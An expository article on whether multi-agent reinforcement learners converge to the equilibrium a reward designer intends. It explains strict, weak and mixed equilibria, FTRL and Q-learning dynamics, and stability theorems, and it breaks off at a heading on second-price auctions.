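# Do multi-agent reinforcement learners reach the equilibrium the reward designer intended? The evidence and the role of strictness

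## Games, equilibria and learning agents: the basic concepts

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the study of several agents that learn by trial and error in the same environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward that depends on what all the agents did, and shifts towards the actions that earned high rewards. Applications include warehouse robots, self-driving cars and automated trading (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, 2024).

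The reward designer chooses the agents' rewards, usually with one pattern of joint behaviour in mind (the target). The designer looks for rewards that make the target an equilibrium, meaning that no agent would gain by abandoning it alone. *Designing Equilibria in Concurrent Games with Social Welfare and Temporal Logic Constraints* (2023) gives a small example with two robots on a grid. In one pattern of movement the robots never share a cell, and in another they repeatedly meet in the same cell. Each robot receives an average reward of 1/2 either way and cannot raise it by changing its own moves, so both patterns are equilibria, although the designer wants only the first. Adding a bonus for certain moves steers the robots onto the wanted paths. In *Coordinating the Crowd* (2019), a program acts as the designer by learning a modifier that it adds to the rewards of self-interested agents.

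Showing that the target is an equilibrium does not show that learning agents will reach it. An equilibrium check holds the other agents' behaviour fixed and tests whether one agent would gain by changing its own. In training, all the agents change their behaviour at once, often starting far from the target. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calls equilibrium a perfectly good consistency condition but a bad convergence target. Rawat warns in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (2026) that even an agent learning alone can settle on inferior behaviour with no sign that anything is wrong.

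### Matrix games and their equilibria

A matrix game is a one-shot game in which each agent picks one action and a table gives every agent's reward. The best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each cooperate (C) or defect (D). The row agent's reward comes first in each table entry.

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is an action, or a random mixture of actions, that earns an agent the most given what the others do. Here D is the best response to C, earning 5 rather than 3, and to D, earning 1 rather than 0. An action is dominant if it is at least as good as every other action no matter what the other agents do, and strictly dominant if it is always better, as D is here.

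A Nash equilibrium is a joint behaviour in which every agent plays a best response to the others. In the prisoner's dilemma the only Nash equilibrium is (D, D), where each agent gets a reward of 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated. An equilibrium is therefore not necessarily a good outcome, and a designer who wants cooperation has to change the rewards.

At (D, D), an agent that switches to C alone reduces its payoff from 1 to 0. An equilibrium is strict if any agent that deviates alone gets a strictly lower payoff. Its margin is the least that any agent loses by deviating alone, which is 1 here.

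In a weak equilibrium at least one agent has another strategy that does equally well, and the margin is zero. Garrido-Merchán gives a game in which both agents receive the same single number:

| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1 | 0 |
| **b** | 1 | 1 |

The pairs (a, c), (b, c) and (b, d) are all weak equilibria. At (a, c), for instance, the row agent can switch to b and still get 1. Action b is weakly dominant because it ties with a against c and beats it against d. Playing a instead of b therefore lowers the row agent's payoff only when its partner plays d.

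A mixed equilibrium is one in which at least one agent randomises. In matching pennies, two agents each show heads or tails; one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Whatever pair of coins they show, one of them would rather have shown the other side, so the game has no equilibrium in fixed actions. In the only equilibrium, both agents play heads with probability one half. Every mixed equilibrium is weak, because an agent willing to randomise between two actions must expect the same reward from each, so it could drop one of them without losing any expected reward. A strict equilibrium is therefore always pure, meaning that every agent plays one action for certain. Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed equilibria are allowed, but matching pennies shows that a game need not have a strict one.

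### The example game

A simple game can show most of what matters about strictness. Two agents each choose A or B, and the designer's target is (A, A).

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1, 1 | 0, 1−d |
| **B** | 1−d, 0 | b, b |

Suppose the other agent plays A with probability $p$. Playing A then earns $p$ on average, and playing B earns $p(1-d) + (1-p)b$. Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of A over B:

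$$pd - (1-p)b$$

At the target itself $p = 1$ and the advantage is just $d$. If $d$ is positive, an agent that leaves the target alone loses $d$, so the target is strict and $d$ is its margin. If $d$ is 0, a lone deviator gets 1 as before and the target is weak. (If $d$ is negative, the target is no equilibrium at all.)

The number $b$ does not affect whether the target is an equilibrium, but it can change which action is better for an agent whose partner is still experimenting. If $d = 0.25$ and $b = 0.75$, the target is strict, but A gives a higher expected reward only when the partner plays A more than three quarters of the time. In general, when both numbers are positive, the two actions give equal expected rewards at $p = b/(b+d)$, and there is a mixed equilibrium in which both agents play A with that probability. If $d = 0$ and $b = 0.75$, the advantage of A is $-(1-p)b$, which is negative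 for every $p$ below 1. The target is still an equilibrium, but B is weakly dominant, and even against a partner who plays A 99% of the time, B's expected reward is higher by 0.0075. If $d = 0$ and $b$ is negative, the target is just as weak, but A is weakly dominant. Weakness alone therefore does not determine which action an agent near the target will favor.

### Markov games

In most applications, agents choose actions repeatedly. A Markov game models this with a set of states, where the joint action in each state determines the rewards and the probabilities of the next state. An agent's policy gives its action, or its probabilities over actions, in every state. The agent tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. A matrix game is the special case with a single state and a single step.

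*Equilibrium in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (D'Andrea and Light, 2026) uses an investment game with two agents and two states, poor (0) and rich (1). Each agent receives a reward of 1 per step in the rich state and 0 in the poor state, and investing reduces its reward by 1/2 in either state. In the rich state, investing has no effect on what happens next, so it only lowers the agent's reward. In the poor state, each agent that invests adds 1/3 to the probability of becoming rich. With a discount factor of $\gamma = 4/5$, an agent in the poor state strictly prefers to invest exactly when the other invests with probability below 1/2. The game has three Markov perfect equilibria, meaning that each agent's policy is a best response to the other's from every state. In two of them, exactly one agent invests in the poor state. In the third, both invest there with probability 1/2.

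If the other agents' policies in a Markov game stay fixed, those agents are effectively part of the environment, and the remaining agent faces an ordinary single-agent learning problem whose optimal policy is its best response. Garrido-Merchán stresses that this equivalence is exact only while the other policies stay fixed, which they never do when every agent is training. The same joint action can then lead to different futures at different points in training, because the other agents have changed what they will do later. D'Andrea and Light add that Markov perfect equilibria are hard to compute, so one should not generally expect standard decentralised learners to converge to them.

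### Three kinds of learner

No-regret methods come from the theory of repeated decisions. An agent's regret after $T$ rounds is the total reward that its best single fixed action would have earned against what the others actually did, minus the total it did earn. Say the agent that wants to match in matching pennies plays ten rounds and breaks even, while its opponent shows heads seven times. Always playing heads would have earned 7 − 3 = 4, so the regret is 4, or 0.4 per round. A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round vanishes (or turns negative) as play goes on. Most of the theory concerns one family of such methods, follow the regularized leader (FTRL). The agent keeps a running score $y_a$ for each action $a$, and every round adds to it a step size $\eta$ times the reward which that action earned or would have earned. It then picks the probabilities that maximise its expected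 score minus a penalty term, which stops it from jumping to whichever action is currently ahead. With an entropy penalty the result is exponential weights:

$$x_a = \frac{e^{y_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{y_{a'}}}$$

where $x_a$ is the probability of playing $a$. An agent that sees only the reward of the action it took can still run the method. Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos (2021), in *Survival of the strictest*, describe the usual device: divide the reward received by the probability of the action taken, count zero for the other actions, and mix in a little random exploration so that no probability gets too small. In the example game, the logarithm of the odds of A against B moves each round by $\eta$ times $pd - (1-p)b$ on average.

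Q-learning estimates how much each action is worth. The agent stores a number $Q(s,a)$ for every state and action, its current estimate of the discounted reward that follows from taking $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After receiving reward $r$ and arriving in state $s'$, it corrects the estimate by a fraction $\alpha$ of the error:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

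A matrix game has no next state, so $Q(a)$ is a running average of the rewards from playing $a$. The agent mostly plays the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries the others, either by picking at random a small share of the time (ε-greedy) or by giving each action a probability proportional to $e^{Q(a)/\tau}$, where $\tau$ is a temperature (Boltzmann exploration). Boltzmann exploration looks like exponential weights but behaves differently, because Q-learning averages rewards while exponential weights add them up. Against a partner who always plays A, even a tiny positive $d$ accumulates under exponential weights until the agent plays A almost always. Under Q-learning, the gap between the two estimates stays at about $d$, so at a fixed temperature the agent keeps playing B some of the time.

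Policy-gradient methods skip the estimates, or use them only as an aid, and adjust the policy directly to raise expected reward. If an agent in the example game plays A with probability $x$, the derivative of its expected reward with respect to $x$ is $pd - (1-p)b$. The simplest version takes a small step in the direction of the derivative, keeping $x$ between 0 and 1. In practice the agent does not know the derivative and estimates it from sampled episodes, as in the classic algorithm REINFORCE. Actor-critic methods also train a critic, which estimates how good each action is, and use its estimates to update the policy. Deep versions of these learners replace the tables with neural networks and have fewer theoretical guarantees. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that independent Q-learning and IPPO, a popular policy-gradient method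 in which each agent trains separately, have no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium.

### What it means to converge

A claim that learning "converges to equilibrium" can mean several things. Last-iterate convergence means that the agents' current strategies approach the equilibrium, whereas time-average convergence requires this only of their average over the whole run. A designer who deploys the agents as they stand at the end of training gets the last iterate, so time-average convergence alone is of little use to them. Garrido-Merchán simulated matching pennies with fictitious play, a learning rule in which each agent best-responds to how often the other has played each side. After 20,000 rounds, each agent had played heads 50.25% of the time, very near the equilibrium of 50%. But in every round each agent played one side with certainty, in runs of growing length, so an opponent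 who knew its current strategy could have beaten it every time.

The best-known general guarantee is that if all agents are no-regret learners, the time-averaged distribution of their joint play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over joint actions from which no agent gains by committing in advance to one fixed action. An example in rock-paper-scissors is the distribution that puts probability 1/3 each on both agents playing rock, both playing paper and both playing scissors. Each agent averages 0, and an agent that committed to rock would still average 0 because it would meet all three actions equally often. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because an agent that knew a round of rock was coming would play paper. Giannou and colleagues cite a result of Viossat and Zapechelnyuk that a coarse correlated equilibrium can even consist entirely of strictly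 dominated actions, which are actions that some alternative beats whatever the other agents do. The guarantee holds in every matrix game, but it does not ensure that the agents reach the equilibrium the designer intended.

No comparable guarantee exists for the last iterate. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no deterministic, memoryless learning rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game if each agent updates without using the others' reward functions. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, proved a broader impossibility result for all dynamics that meet a minimal set of requirements. Positive results therefore have to restrict either the games or the equilibria they cover.

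Convergence claims also depend on where learning starts. Global convergence means that learning reaches the equilibrium from every starting point, and local convergence means that it does so from every point close enough to the equilibrium. An equilibrium with the local property is attracting, and the set of starting points from which learning reaches it is its basin of attraction. Being a fixed point is a weaker property, because agents that start exactly at the equilibrium stay there but a small disturbance may move them away permanently. In *From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets*, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2018) argue against relying on Nash equilibria because these, though fixed points of the learning dynamics, do not capture how the system behaves.

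Giannou and colleagues point out that global convergence to any one equilibrium is impossible in a game with several. A designer might therefore try to make the target the only equilibrium, as *Minimally Modifying a Markov Game to Achieve Any Nash Equilibrium and Value* (2023) aims to do. But no-regret learners can cycle or behave chaotically even in games with a single equilibrium. For FTRL, Giannou and colleagues could prove only the local result that strict equilibria attract nearby play and mixed ones do not. In the example game with $d$ and $b$ both positive, (A, A) and (B, B) are both strict. Agents that start near either one will probably stay there, so whether they learn the designer's target depends on where they begin.

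## Why learners settle at strict equilibria

### What independent learners cannot do

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call learning rules like those described so far uncoupled, because no agent's updates depend on the other agents' reward functions. They show that no uncoupled rule reaches Nash equilibrium in every game, or even in every game with a single equilibrium. If agents could use each other's reward functions, each agent in a single-equilibrium game could compute the equilibrium and move steadily towards it.

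One version of the proof uses three agents in a circle. Each has two actions and is rewarded for choosing differently from the next agent. In the only equilibrium, all three play each action with probability 1/2. A slight change to agent 3's rewards moves agent 1's equilibrium probability, say to 0.52, because in a mixed equilibrium agent 1's probabilities must leave agent 3 indifferent. The other two equilibrium probabilities stay at 1/2. A rule that converges in the changed game must stand still at (0.52, 1/2, 1/2). But agent 1's own rewards are the same in both games, and its rule cannot depend on agent 3's, so agent 1 must also stand still at that point in the original game, where it should be moving back to 1/2. The same argument applies to the other two agents. None of them corrects its own displacement, so the matrix that describes motion near the equilibrium has only zeros on its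 diagonal. Its eigenvalues therefore sum to zero and cannot all have the negative real parts that a return to equilibrium requires.

That equilibrium is mixed, but strictness would not have helped if the agents had chosen from a continuum of actions. In another example from the same paper, two agents each pick a point in a disk, and each wants to match a function of the other's point. The only equilibrium has both agents at the centre, and it is strict. Yet if one agent moves slightly away from the centre, the other's best response is to move twice as far away. Hart and Mas-Colell show that an uncoupled rule cannot both be stable in this game and converge in similar ones. In matrix games with finitely many actions, however, an agent's action in a strict equilibrium remains its best response when the others deviate a little. The positive results below all depend on this.

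The 2003 theorem concerns smooth, deterministic rules in continuous time that react only to the current strategies. Randomness and a little memory get around it. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium*, give a rule that needs to remember only two rounds. If all the agents did exactly the same thing in both rounds and an agent's own action was a best response, it repeats that action. Otherwise it picks one at random. Sooner or later the agents hit on a pure equilibrium twice in a row by luck, and from then on they stay there. The rule reaches a pure equilibrium with probability 1 in every game that has one. (Remembering a single round suffices only in special cases, such as two-agent games in which every best response is unique.)

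However, this rule is a blind search, and ten agents with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions to search. If the game has several pure equilibria, which one the agents find depends on chance, and they stop at a weak equilibrium as readily as at a strict one. The rule is therefore not much use to a designer who wants a particular equilibrium.

Milionis and colleagues prove a broader impossibility theorem that does not assume uncoupledness. Since there is no general guarantee of convergence, it makes more sense to ask which equilibria attract learners that come near them.

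### The equivalence theorem

Giannou and colleagues proved that, for FTRL learners in almost all matrix games, an equilibrium is stable and attracting with high probability if and only if it is strict. An equilibrium is stable if play that starts close enough to it stays within any chosen distance of it forever, and attracting if play that starts close enough converges to it. Neither can be certain when rewards are noisy, because one unlucky estimate can push the agents away permanently. The theorem therefore guarantees a probability as close to 1 as desired, provided that the steps are small enough.

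In symbols, the FTRL update in round $n$ is

$$y_{a,n+1} = y_{a,n} + \eta_n \hat v_{a,n}, \qquad x_{n+1} = \arg\max_x \Big\{ \sum_a x_a\, y_{a,n+1} - h(x) \Big\}$$

Here $\eta_n$ is the step size, $\hat v_{a,n}$ is the agent's estimate of what action $a$ was worth, and $h$ is the penalty term. Exponential weights never reduce a probability to exactly zero, but a quadratic penalty, $h(x) = \tfrac12 \sum_a x_a^2$, gives a method that can drop an action completely.

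The estimate consists of the true expected reward, a random error that averages to zero, and a systematic error, or bias. Let $B_n$ be a bound on the size of the bias in round $n$, and $M_n^2$ a bound on the mean square of the whole estimate. The proof that strict equilibria attract uses three conditions:

- $\sum_n \eta_n = \infty$, so that the steps do not shrink so fast that learning stalls;
- $B_n \to 0$ and $\sum_n \eta_n B_n < \infty$, so that the bias has a limited total effect;
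- $\sum_n \eta_n^2 M_n^2 < \infty$, so that the random errors do too.

Agents easily meet these conditions if they find out after every round what each of their actions would have earned. Their estimates are then unbiased and bounded, so a step size such as $1/n$ works.

Agents that see only their own rewards have a harder time. They use the device described earlier, dividing each reward by the probability of the action taken and exploring uniformly at random in a share $\varepsilon_n$ of rounds. When all the agents explore in this way, they distort each other's rewards, which creates a bias of order $\varepsilon_n$. Less exploration reduces the bias, but it means dividing by smaller probabilities, and the mean square of the estimates grows like $1/\varepsilon_n$. The conditions on bias and random error become

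$$\varepsilon_n \to 0, \qquad \sum_n \eta_n \varepsilon_n < \infty, \qquad \sum_n \frac{\eta_n^2}{\varepsilon_n} < \infty.$$

If the step size falls like $1/n^p$ and exploration like $1/n^q$, this requires $p + q > 1$ and $2p - q > 1$, with $p$ at most 1 so that learning does not stall. Giannou and colleagues say a popular choice is $p$ slightly above 2/3 and $q$ slightly above 1/3. With $p = 0.7$, $q = 0.35$ and both schedules starting from 1, the agents still explore about 4% of the time after 10,000 rounds and 0.8% after a million.

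The sums must be small as well as finite. In the proof, the largest permitted value of $\sum_n \eta_n^2 M_n^2$ is proportional to the accepted risk that play escapes, so reducing that risk from 1% to 0.1% requires making the sum ten times smaller.

According to the theorem, the equilibria that attract learners are the strict ones, even when agents see only their own rewards. Poor information slows down an agent learning alone, and in this setting it means that agents need more careful schedules, but it does not reduce the number of equilibria that attract them.

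### Why a strict equilibrium pulls play in

In the example game with $d = 0.25$ and $b = 0.75$, suppose both agents play A with probability 0.9. The advantage of A is 0.9 × 0.25 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.15 for each agent. Under exponential weights, the log-odds of A rise by $0.15\eta$ on average, so both agents play A a little more often, and the advantage grows. The same happens near any strict equilibrium. When the others always play their target actions, each agent's target action has a higher expected reward than its alternatives by at least the margin. Expected rewards change continuously with the others' probabilities, so the target action remains the best choice as long as the others play their target actions with high enough probability.

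To turn this into a proof, Giannou and colleagues need a measure of distance that suits every penalty term. They use a quantity called the Fenchel coupling, which compares the target strategies $x^*$ with the agents' current scores $y$:

$$F = h(x^*) + \max_x \{\langle y, x\rangle - h(x)\} - \langle y, x^*\rangle$$

The angle brackets mean multiplying two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the products. $F$ is never negative, and play approaches the target as $F$ falls to zero. For exponential weights and a pure target, $F$ is the sum over agents of $-\log$ of the probability of the target action. This sum is 0.21 when both agents in the example play A with probability 0.9.

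In each round,

$$F_{n+1} \le F_n + \eta_n(\text{drift}_n + \text{noise}_n + \text{bias}_n) + \frac{\eta_n^2}{2K}\|\hat v_n\|^2$$

where $K$ is a constant that depends on the penalty. The drift is $\langle v(x_n), x_n - x^*\rangle$, where $v(x_n)$ lists the true expected reward of every action. It compares what the agents expect from their current strategies with what each could get by switching to its target action. In the example, each agent forgoes 0.15 in the 10% of rounds in which it plays B, so the drift is −0.03 for the two together. Near a strict equilibrium the drift is always negative except at the equilibrium itself. Giannou and colleagues prove that in matrix games this property is equivalent to strictness. The noise and bias terms come from the errors in the estimates, and the last term from taking steps of finite size.

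The proof first shows that play stays close to the equilibrium. Let $r$ be small enough that the drift is never positive while $F$ is below $4r$, and suppose the agents start with $F$ below $r$. Doob's maximal inequality limits the chance that a running total of random errors ever exceeds a given level. If the steps are small enough, then with the desired probability the accumulated noise, bias and step-size terms each stay below $r$ forever. $F$ then cannot reach $4r$, because it started below $r$, the errors have added less than $3r$, and the drift has not raised it.

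We still have to show that play converges to the target rather than just staying near it. If play stayed at least some fixed distance from the target, the drift would be below some negative number $-c$ in every round. Because the step sizes add up to infinity, the total drift would go to minus infinity while the errors remained small by comparison, and $F$ would eventually become negative, which is impossible. Play must therefore come arbitrarily close to the target again and again. Apart from errors with a finite total, $F$ never rises on average, so it converges to a limit, which must be zero because play keeps returning arbitrarily close to the target.

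### Why a mixed equilibrium does not hold play

At a mixed equilibrium, the actions an agent uses earn the same on average, but in any single round they usually earn different amounts. In matching pennies, whichever side the opponent shows, one choice wins 1 and the other loses 1. Suppose an agent uses exponential weights with $\eta = 0.1$, sees what both choices would have earned, and starts exactly at the equilibrium, where it plays heads with probability 0.5. After one round, its log-odds have moved by 0.2, and it plays heads with probability 0.55 or 0.45, so it always leaves the equilibrium after the first round.

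The general proof is similar. Under any FTRL method with a penalty of the usual form, a difference between the estimates for two actions in use changes the agent's probabilities. Play can therefore stay very close to the equilibrium only if the estimates are nearly equal in every round. In a generic game (one without coincidental ties among the rewards), the estimates always have some chance of differing by more than this, so play has a positive probability of leaving any small enough neighbourhood of the equilibrium, whatever the step sizes.

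How small the neighbourhood must be depends on the step size. With $\eta = 0.001$, one round of matching pennies moves the probability of heads by only 0.0005. The proof shows that noise can move the agents out of a tiny region around the equilibrium, but not that they drift steadily outwards or end up far away.

The instability theorem also covers only mixed equilibria. A target can be weak without being mixed, as (A, A) is in the example game when $d = 0$. The title result of the 2021 paper, "if and only if it is strict", excludes such cases by assuming a generic game.

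Flokas, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret Learning and Mixed Nash Equilibria*, had earlier proved a related result for FTRL in continuous time and without noise. An agent's scores change at a rate that depends on what the other agents are doing and not on its own scores, so a region of starting points in the space of scores can stretch and bend as it moves but keeps the same volume. An equilibrium in which every action has positive probability could attract all the points around it only by shrinking that volume. A strict equilibrium does not face this obstacle, at least under exponential weights, because the agents approach it as the score of each agent's equilibrium action grows without limit relative to its other scores, so the region moves towards infinity and does not need to shrink.

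Flokas and colleagues state their conclusion for every equilibrium that is not strict, but they assume that at each equilibrium the agents play all of their best responses with positive probability. A pure equilibrium with this property has only one best response per agent and is therefore strict, so the assumption again leaves out pure weak equilibria. They justify it by a theorem that all equilibria have the property in almost all games. This is reasonable for games with arbitrary rewards but less so for designed ones, because a designer who gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure will produce ties very often.

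Boone and Mertikopoulos (2023) closed this gap in *The Equivalence of Dynamic and Strategic Stability under Regularized Learning in Games*. Their main theorem implies that a pure joint action is stable and attracting if and only if it is a strict equilibrium, with no assumption about ties. The theorem holds for penalties that, like entropy, become infinitely steep as a probability approaches zero. So a pure weak target also cannot be both stable and attracting. The next section explains how agents near such a target may behave, which ranges from drifting away to stopping just short of it.

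### Sets of actions that attract

Some games have no strict equilibrium, and learning in them need not settle on any single joint action. The theorem of Boone and Mertikopoulos also covers these games, because it is about sets of actions. Given a subset of actions for each agent, the subsets are closed under better replies if every action outside an agent's subset earns it strictly less than every action inside, as long as the other agents keep to their own subsets. If each subset contains a single action, this is the definition of a strict equilibrium.

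Suppose matching pennies had a third action, passing, which loses an agent 2 whatever the other does. Heads and tails lose at most 1, so together they form a closed set. FTRL agents that rarely pass at first will, with high probability, learn never to pass, though they may keep switching between heads and tails forever.

Boone and Mertikopoulos proved that the strategies built from such subsets are stable and attracting under FTRL and many of its variants if and only if the subsets are closed under better replies. Every game has at least one minimal closed set (one that contains no smaller closed set), and a minimal set never includes a dominated action. A designer can therefore look for the minimal closed sets in the reward table to see where FTRL agents might settle. If the only one is the whole game, the designer can't use the theorem to predict which actions will survive.

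This prediction is much sharper than the general no-regret guarantee. Boone and Mertikopoulos adapt an example from Viossat and Zapechelnyuk in which two agents each choose among A, B, C and D. An agent earns 1 from A if the other plays A or B, and 0 otherwise. It earns 1 from C if the other plays C or D, and 0 otherwise. B always earns 1/3 less than A, and D always earns 1/3 less than C. Suppose the agents play (B, B) in half the rounds and (D, D) in the other half. Each earns 2/3 in every round, whereas always playing A or always playing C would earn 1 in half the rounds and 0 in the rest, an average of 1/2. The agents therefore have negative regret even though they play only dominated actions. The minimal closed sets in this game are the strict equilibria (A, A) and (C, C), and neither contains B or D.

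Another result in the same paper holds from any starting point. With probability 1, the set of strategies that FTRL agents keep returning to is resilient, which means that for each way an agent might deviate, the set contains some joint strategy at which that deviation would not increase the agent's reward. If play converges to a single point, that point must therefore be a Nash equilibrium. The guarantee is weak for larger sets, and the mixtures of B and D in the example form a resilient set.

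Close to a closed set, learning is fast. Write $S_n$ for the sum of the step sizes up to round $n$. With high probability, agents that start close enough are within the following distances of the set after $n$ rounds, where $C$ and $c$ are positive constants that depend on the game and the method:

| Penalty | Distance after $n$ rounds is at most | With a constant step size |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | $C \max(0,\, 1 - cS_n)$ | zero after finitely many rounds |
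| Entropy (exponential weights) | $C e^{-cS_n}$ | shrinks by a constant factor per round |
| Square root ($h = -4\sum_a \sqrt{x_a}$) | $C/(c + S_n)^2$ | shrinks like $1/n^2$ |

These rates apply even to agents that see only their own rewards, as long as exploration falls more slowly than $1/\sqrt{n}$. They describe the agents' learned strategies before random exploration is added. Shrinking steps slow convergence considerably. With $\eta_n = 1/n$, the sum $S_n$ grows only like $\log n$, so the distance under exponential weights falls like a power of $n$ instead of exponentially.

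A constant step size works here, even though noisy learning usually requires steps that shrink to zero, because the scores of the actions outside the set keep falling further behind. An agent whose log-odds in favour of the target action have reached 20 plays something else about twice in a billion rounds. If an unlucky estimate lowers the log-odds by 1, that rises to about six in a billion, and the next rounds will probably make up the loss. At a mixed equilibrium, the agent has to keep its scores balanced, so an error of the same size noticeably changes its behaviour.

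Boone and Mertikopoulos also simulated EXP3, the version of exponential weights for agents that see only their own rewards, in four games with three agents and two actions each. In all four, play converged to a minimal closed set. Some of these sets were single strict equilibria, and others were larger and contained a family of equilibria.

### A large comparison from 2008

An older experiment covered far more games, although it did not set out to test strictness. Zawadzki, Lipson and Leyton-Brown (2008), in *Empirically Evaluating Multiagent Learning Algorithms*, compared eleven algorithms in repeated two-agent matrix games. They included Q-learning, fictitious play, several gradient methods, a random baseline, and algorithms that computed the game's equilibria before play. The researchers drew 600 games from 13 families, with two to ten actions per agent, and scaled all rewards to lie between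 0 and 1. Every algorithm played every other algorithm and a copy of itself in every game, for a total of 72,600 matches. Each match lasted 100,000 rounds, and only the last 10,000 counted.

Most play settled down. Even GIGA-WoLF, the gradient method least likely to settle, reached steady frequencies of play in 87.0% of its matches. Settling at an equilibrium was less common. AWESOME did so most often, ending at a Nash equilibrium of the matrix game in 54.3% of its matches. A simple program called "determined", which picks the equilibrium that is best for itself and always plays its part in it, was second with 53.1%. Both had computed equilibria in advance, so their results are weak evidence about agents that have to learn from rewards. The opponents also lowered these figures, because a baseline that chooses at random will rarely play its part in an equilibrium. When AWESOME played a copy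 of itself, it nearly always reached an equilibrium, because both copies were set in advance to aim for the same one.

Q-learning did better than the researchers had expected. Although it has no theoretical guarantee of low regret, it had the lowest average regret of all the algorithms, at 0.008 per round, and exactly zero regret in 89.5% of its matches. It also earned more against a copy of itself than any other algorithm did. Its exploration had practically stopped by the time the recorded rounds began, so these results do not apply to Q-learners that keep exploring at a fixed rate.

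The experiment leaves gaps for a reward designer because Zawadzki and colleagues counted convergence to any Nash equilibrium, not to a chosen one, and did not separate strict equilibria from weak ones. Selecting among equilibria was also less of a problem than it could have been, because 58.5% of the games had only one.

In 440 matches, an algorithm had an average regret of 1, the highest possible, which means that it took exactly the wrong action in every recorded round. Almost half of these matches were dispersion games, in which the agents earn nothing if they choose the same action. In these games, fictitious play, or an algorithm built around it, played a copy of itself. With two actions per agent, both ways of choosing differently are strict equilibria. But two identical learners with identical histories make the same choice, earn nothing, and switch together. Strict equilibria attract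 nearby play, but these learners never come near either one. Zawadzki and colleagues suggest that a little noise would have broken the cycle.

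## What learners do when the target is weak or mixed

A weak target cannot be both stable and attracting under methods such as exponential weights, but agents near one can still do several different things. Take the example game with $d = 0$, which makes (A, A) weak, and let both agents use exponential weights with very small steps. Their behaviour then follows the replicator equation, in which the log-odds of A change at a rate equal to A's current advantage over B. That advantage is $-(1-p)b$ against a partner who plays A with probability $p$. If the two agents play A with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, then

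$$\frac{dp_1}{dt} = -b\,p_1(1-p_1)(1-p_2), \qquad \frac{dp_2}{dt} = -b\,p_2(1-p_2)(1-p_1)$$

One unit of time corresponds to $1/\eta$ rounds.

### Targets that agents abandon

If $b$ is positive, B is better whenever the partner has any chance of playing B. Both agents learn to play A less often, and the more often each plays B, the better B becomes for the other. They end at (B, B), which is a strict equilibrium.

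The agents leave the target slowly, because B's advantage is proportional to how often the partner plays B. With $b = 0.75$, agents that start by playing A 99% of the time take 137 units of time to reach 50%. If they start at 99.9%, they take 1,340 units, or 13,400 rounds at $\eta = 0.1$. After 5,000 rounds they would still be playing A more than 99.8% of the time, so a designer who checked then could easily conclude that they had learned the target.

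The agents leave A only because each one's use of B gives the other a reason to prefer B. Suppose instead that the second agent always earns 0.25 more from A than from B, whatever the first agent does. Its probability of playing B then falls exponentially towards zero, and the first agent's reason to prefer B disappears too. If both agents start with a 90% probability of playing A, the first agent's probability drops to about 87% and stays there. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) describes this as a known property of the replicator equation. A weakly dominated action can survive from a whole region of starting points if the other agents stop playing the actions against which it does badly.

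The standard example is a monopolist that can either fight a competitor or share the market with it. Fighting is worse for the monopolist than sharing only if the competitor enters. If the competitor learns to stay out quickly enough, the monopolist never learns that sharing would be better when the competitor enters.

### Agents that stop short

If $b$ is negative, A is weakly dominant, and any remaining chance of B in one agent's play makes A better for the other. This sounds like what a designer would want. But divide the first equation by $p_1$ and the second by $p_2$:

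$$\frac{1}{p_1}\frac{dp_1}{dt} = |b|(1-p_1)(1-p_2) = \frac{1}{p_2}\frac{dp_2}{dt}$$

Both probabilities grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio $p_1/p_2$ never changes. Agents that start at 0.4 and 0.8 therefore end at 0.5 and 1. Once the second agent always plays A, the first earns 1 from either action, so it keeps playing B half the time.

The agent that plays B half the time still earns 1 in every round, but its partner earns 1 when they match and 0 when they don't, for an average of 0.5. The first agent can't detect this problem from its own rewards.

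Agents that start close to the target end close to it. For example, agents that start out playing A with probabilities 0.98 and 0.99 end at 0.99 and 1. When the starting probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, the agent that falls short ends up playing A only half the time on average. Different learning rates can also leave one agent short of the target. If both agents start at 0.5 and one learns twice as fast, the faster agent reaches 1 and the slower one stops at 0.71.

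Agents reach (A, A) only if their probabilities of playing B stay exactly equal, and even then they converge slowly. With equal starts and equal learning rates, the remaining probability of B falls like $1/(|b|t)$, because each agent's incentive to play A shrinks as the other plays B less often. With a positive margin, the incentive never drops below a fixed level near the target, and the remaining probability falls like $e^{-dt}$. The table gives the time needed when both agents start at 0.5 and $b = -1$.

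| Remaining probability of B | Weak target ($d = 0$) | Strict target ($d = 0.25$) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 103 | 14 |
| 0.1% | 1,005 | 23 |
| 0.01% | 10,007 | 32 |

Changing the learning rule can help. In *Higher Order Game Dynamics*, agents keep a running total of each action's rewards, then a running total of those totals, which determines their probabilities. An early advantage for A then keeps raising its log-odds at the same rate after the advantage has gone. In the example, the agent that would have stopped at 0.5 continues to 1. The paper proves that under this rule the probability of every weakly dominated action goes to zero if the agents start without a bias in their running totals. The proof assumes continuous time and exact rewards, and it does not cover actions that become weakly dominated only after other actions have disappeared.

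### Learning bidders in second-price auctions

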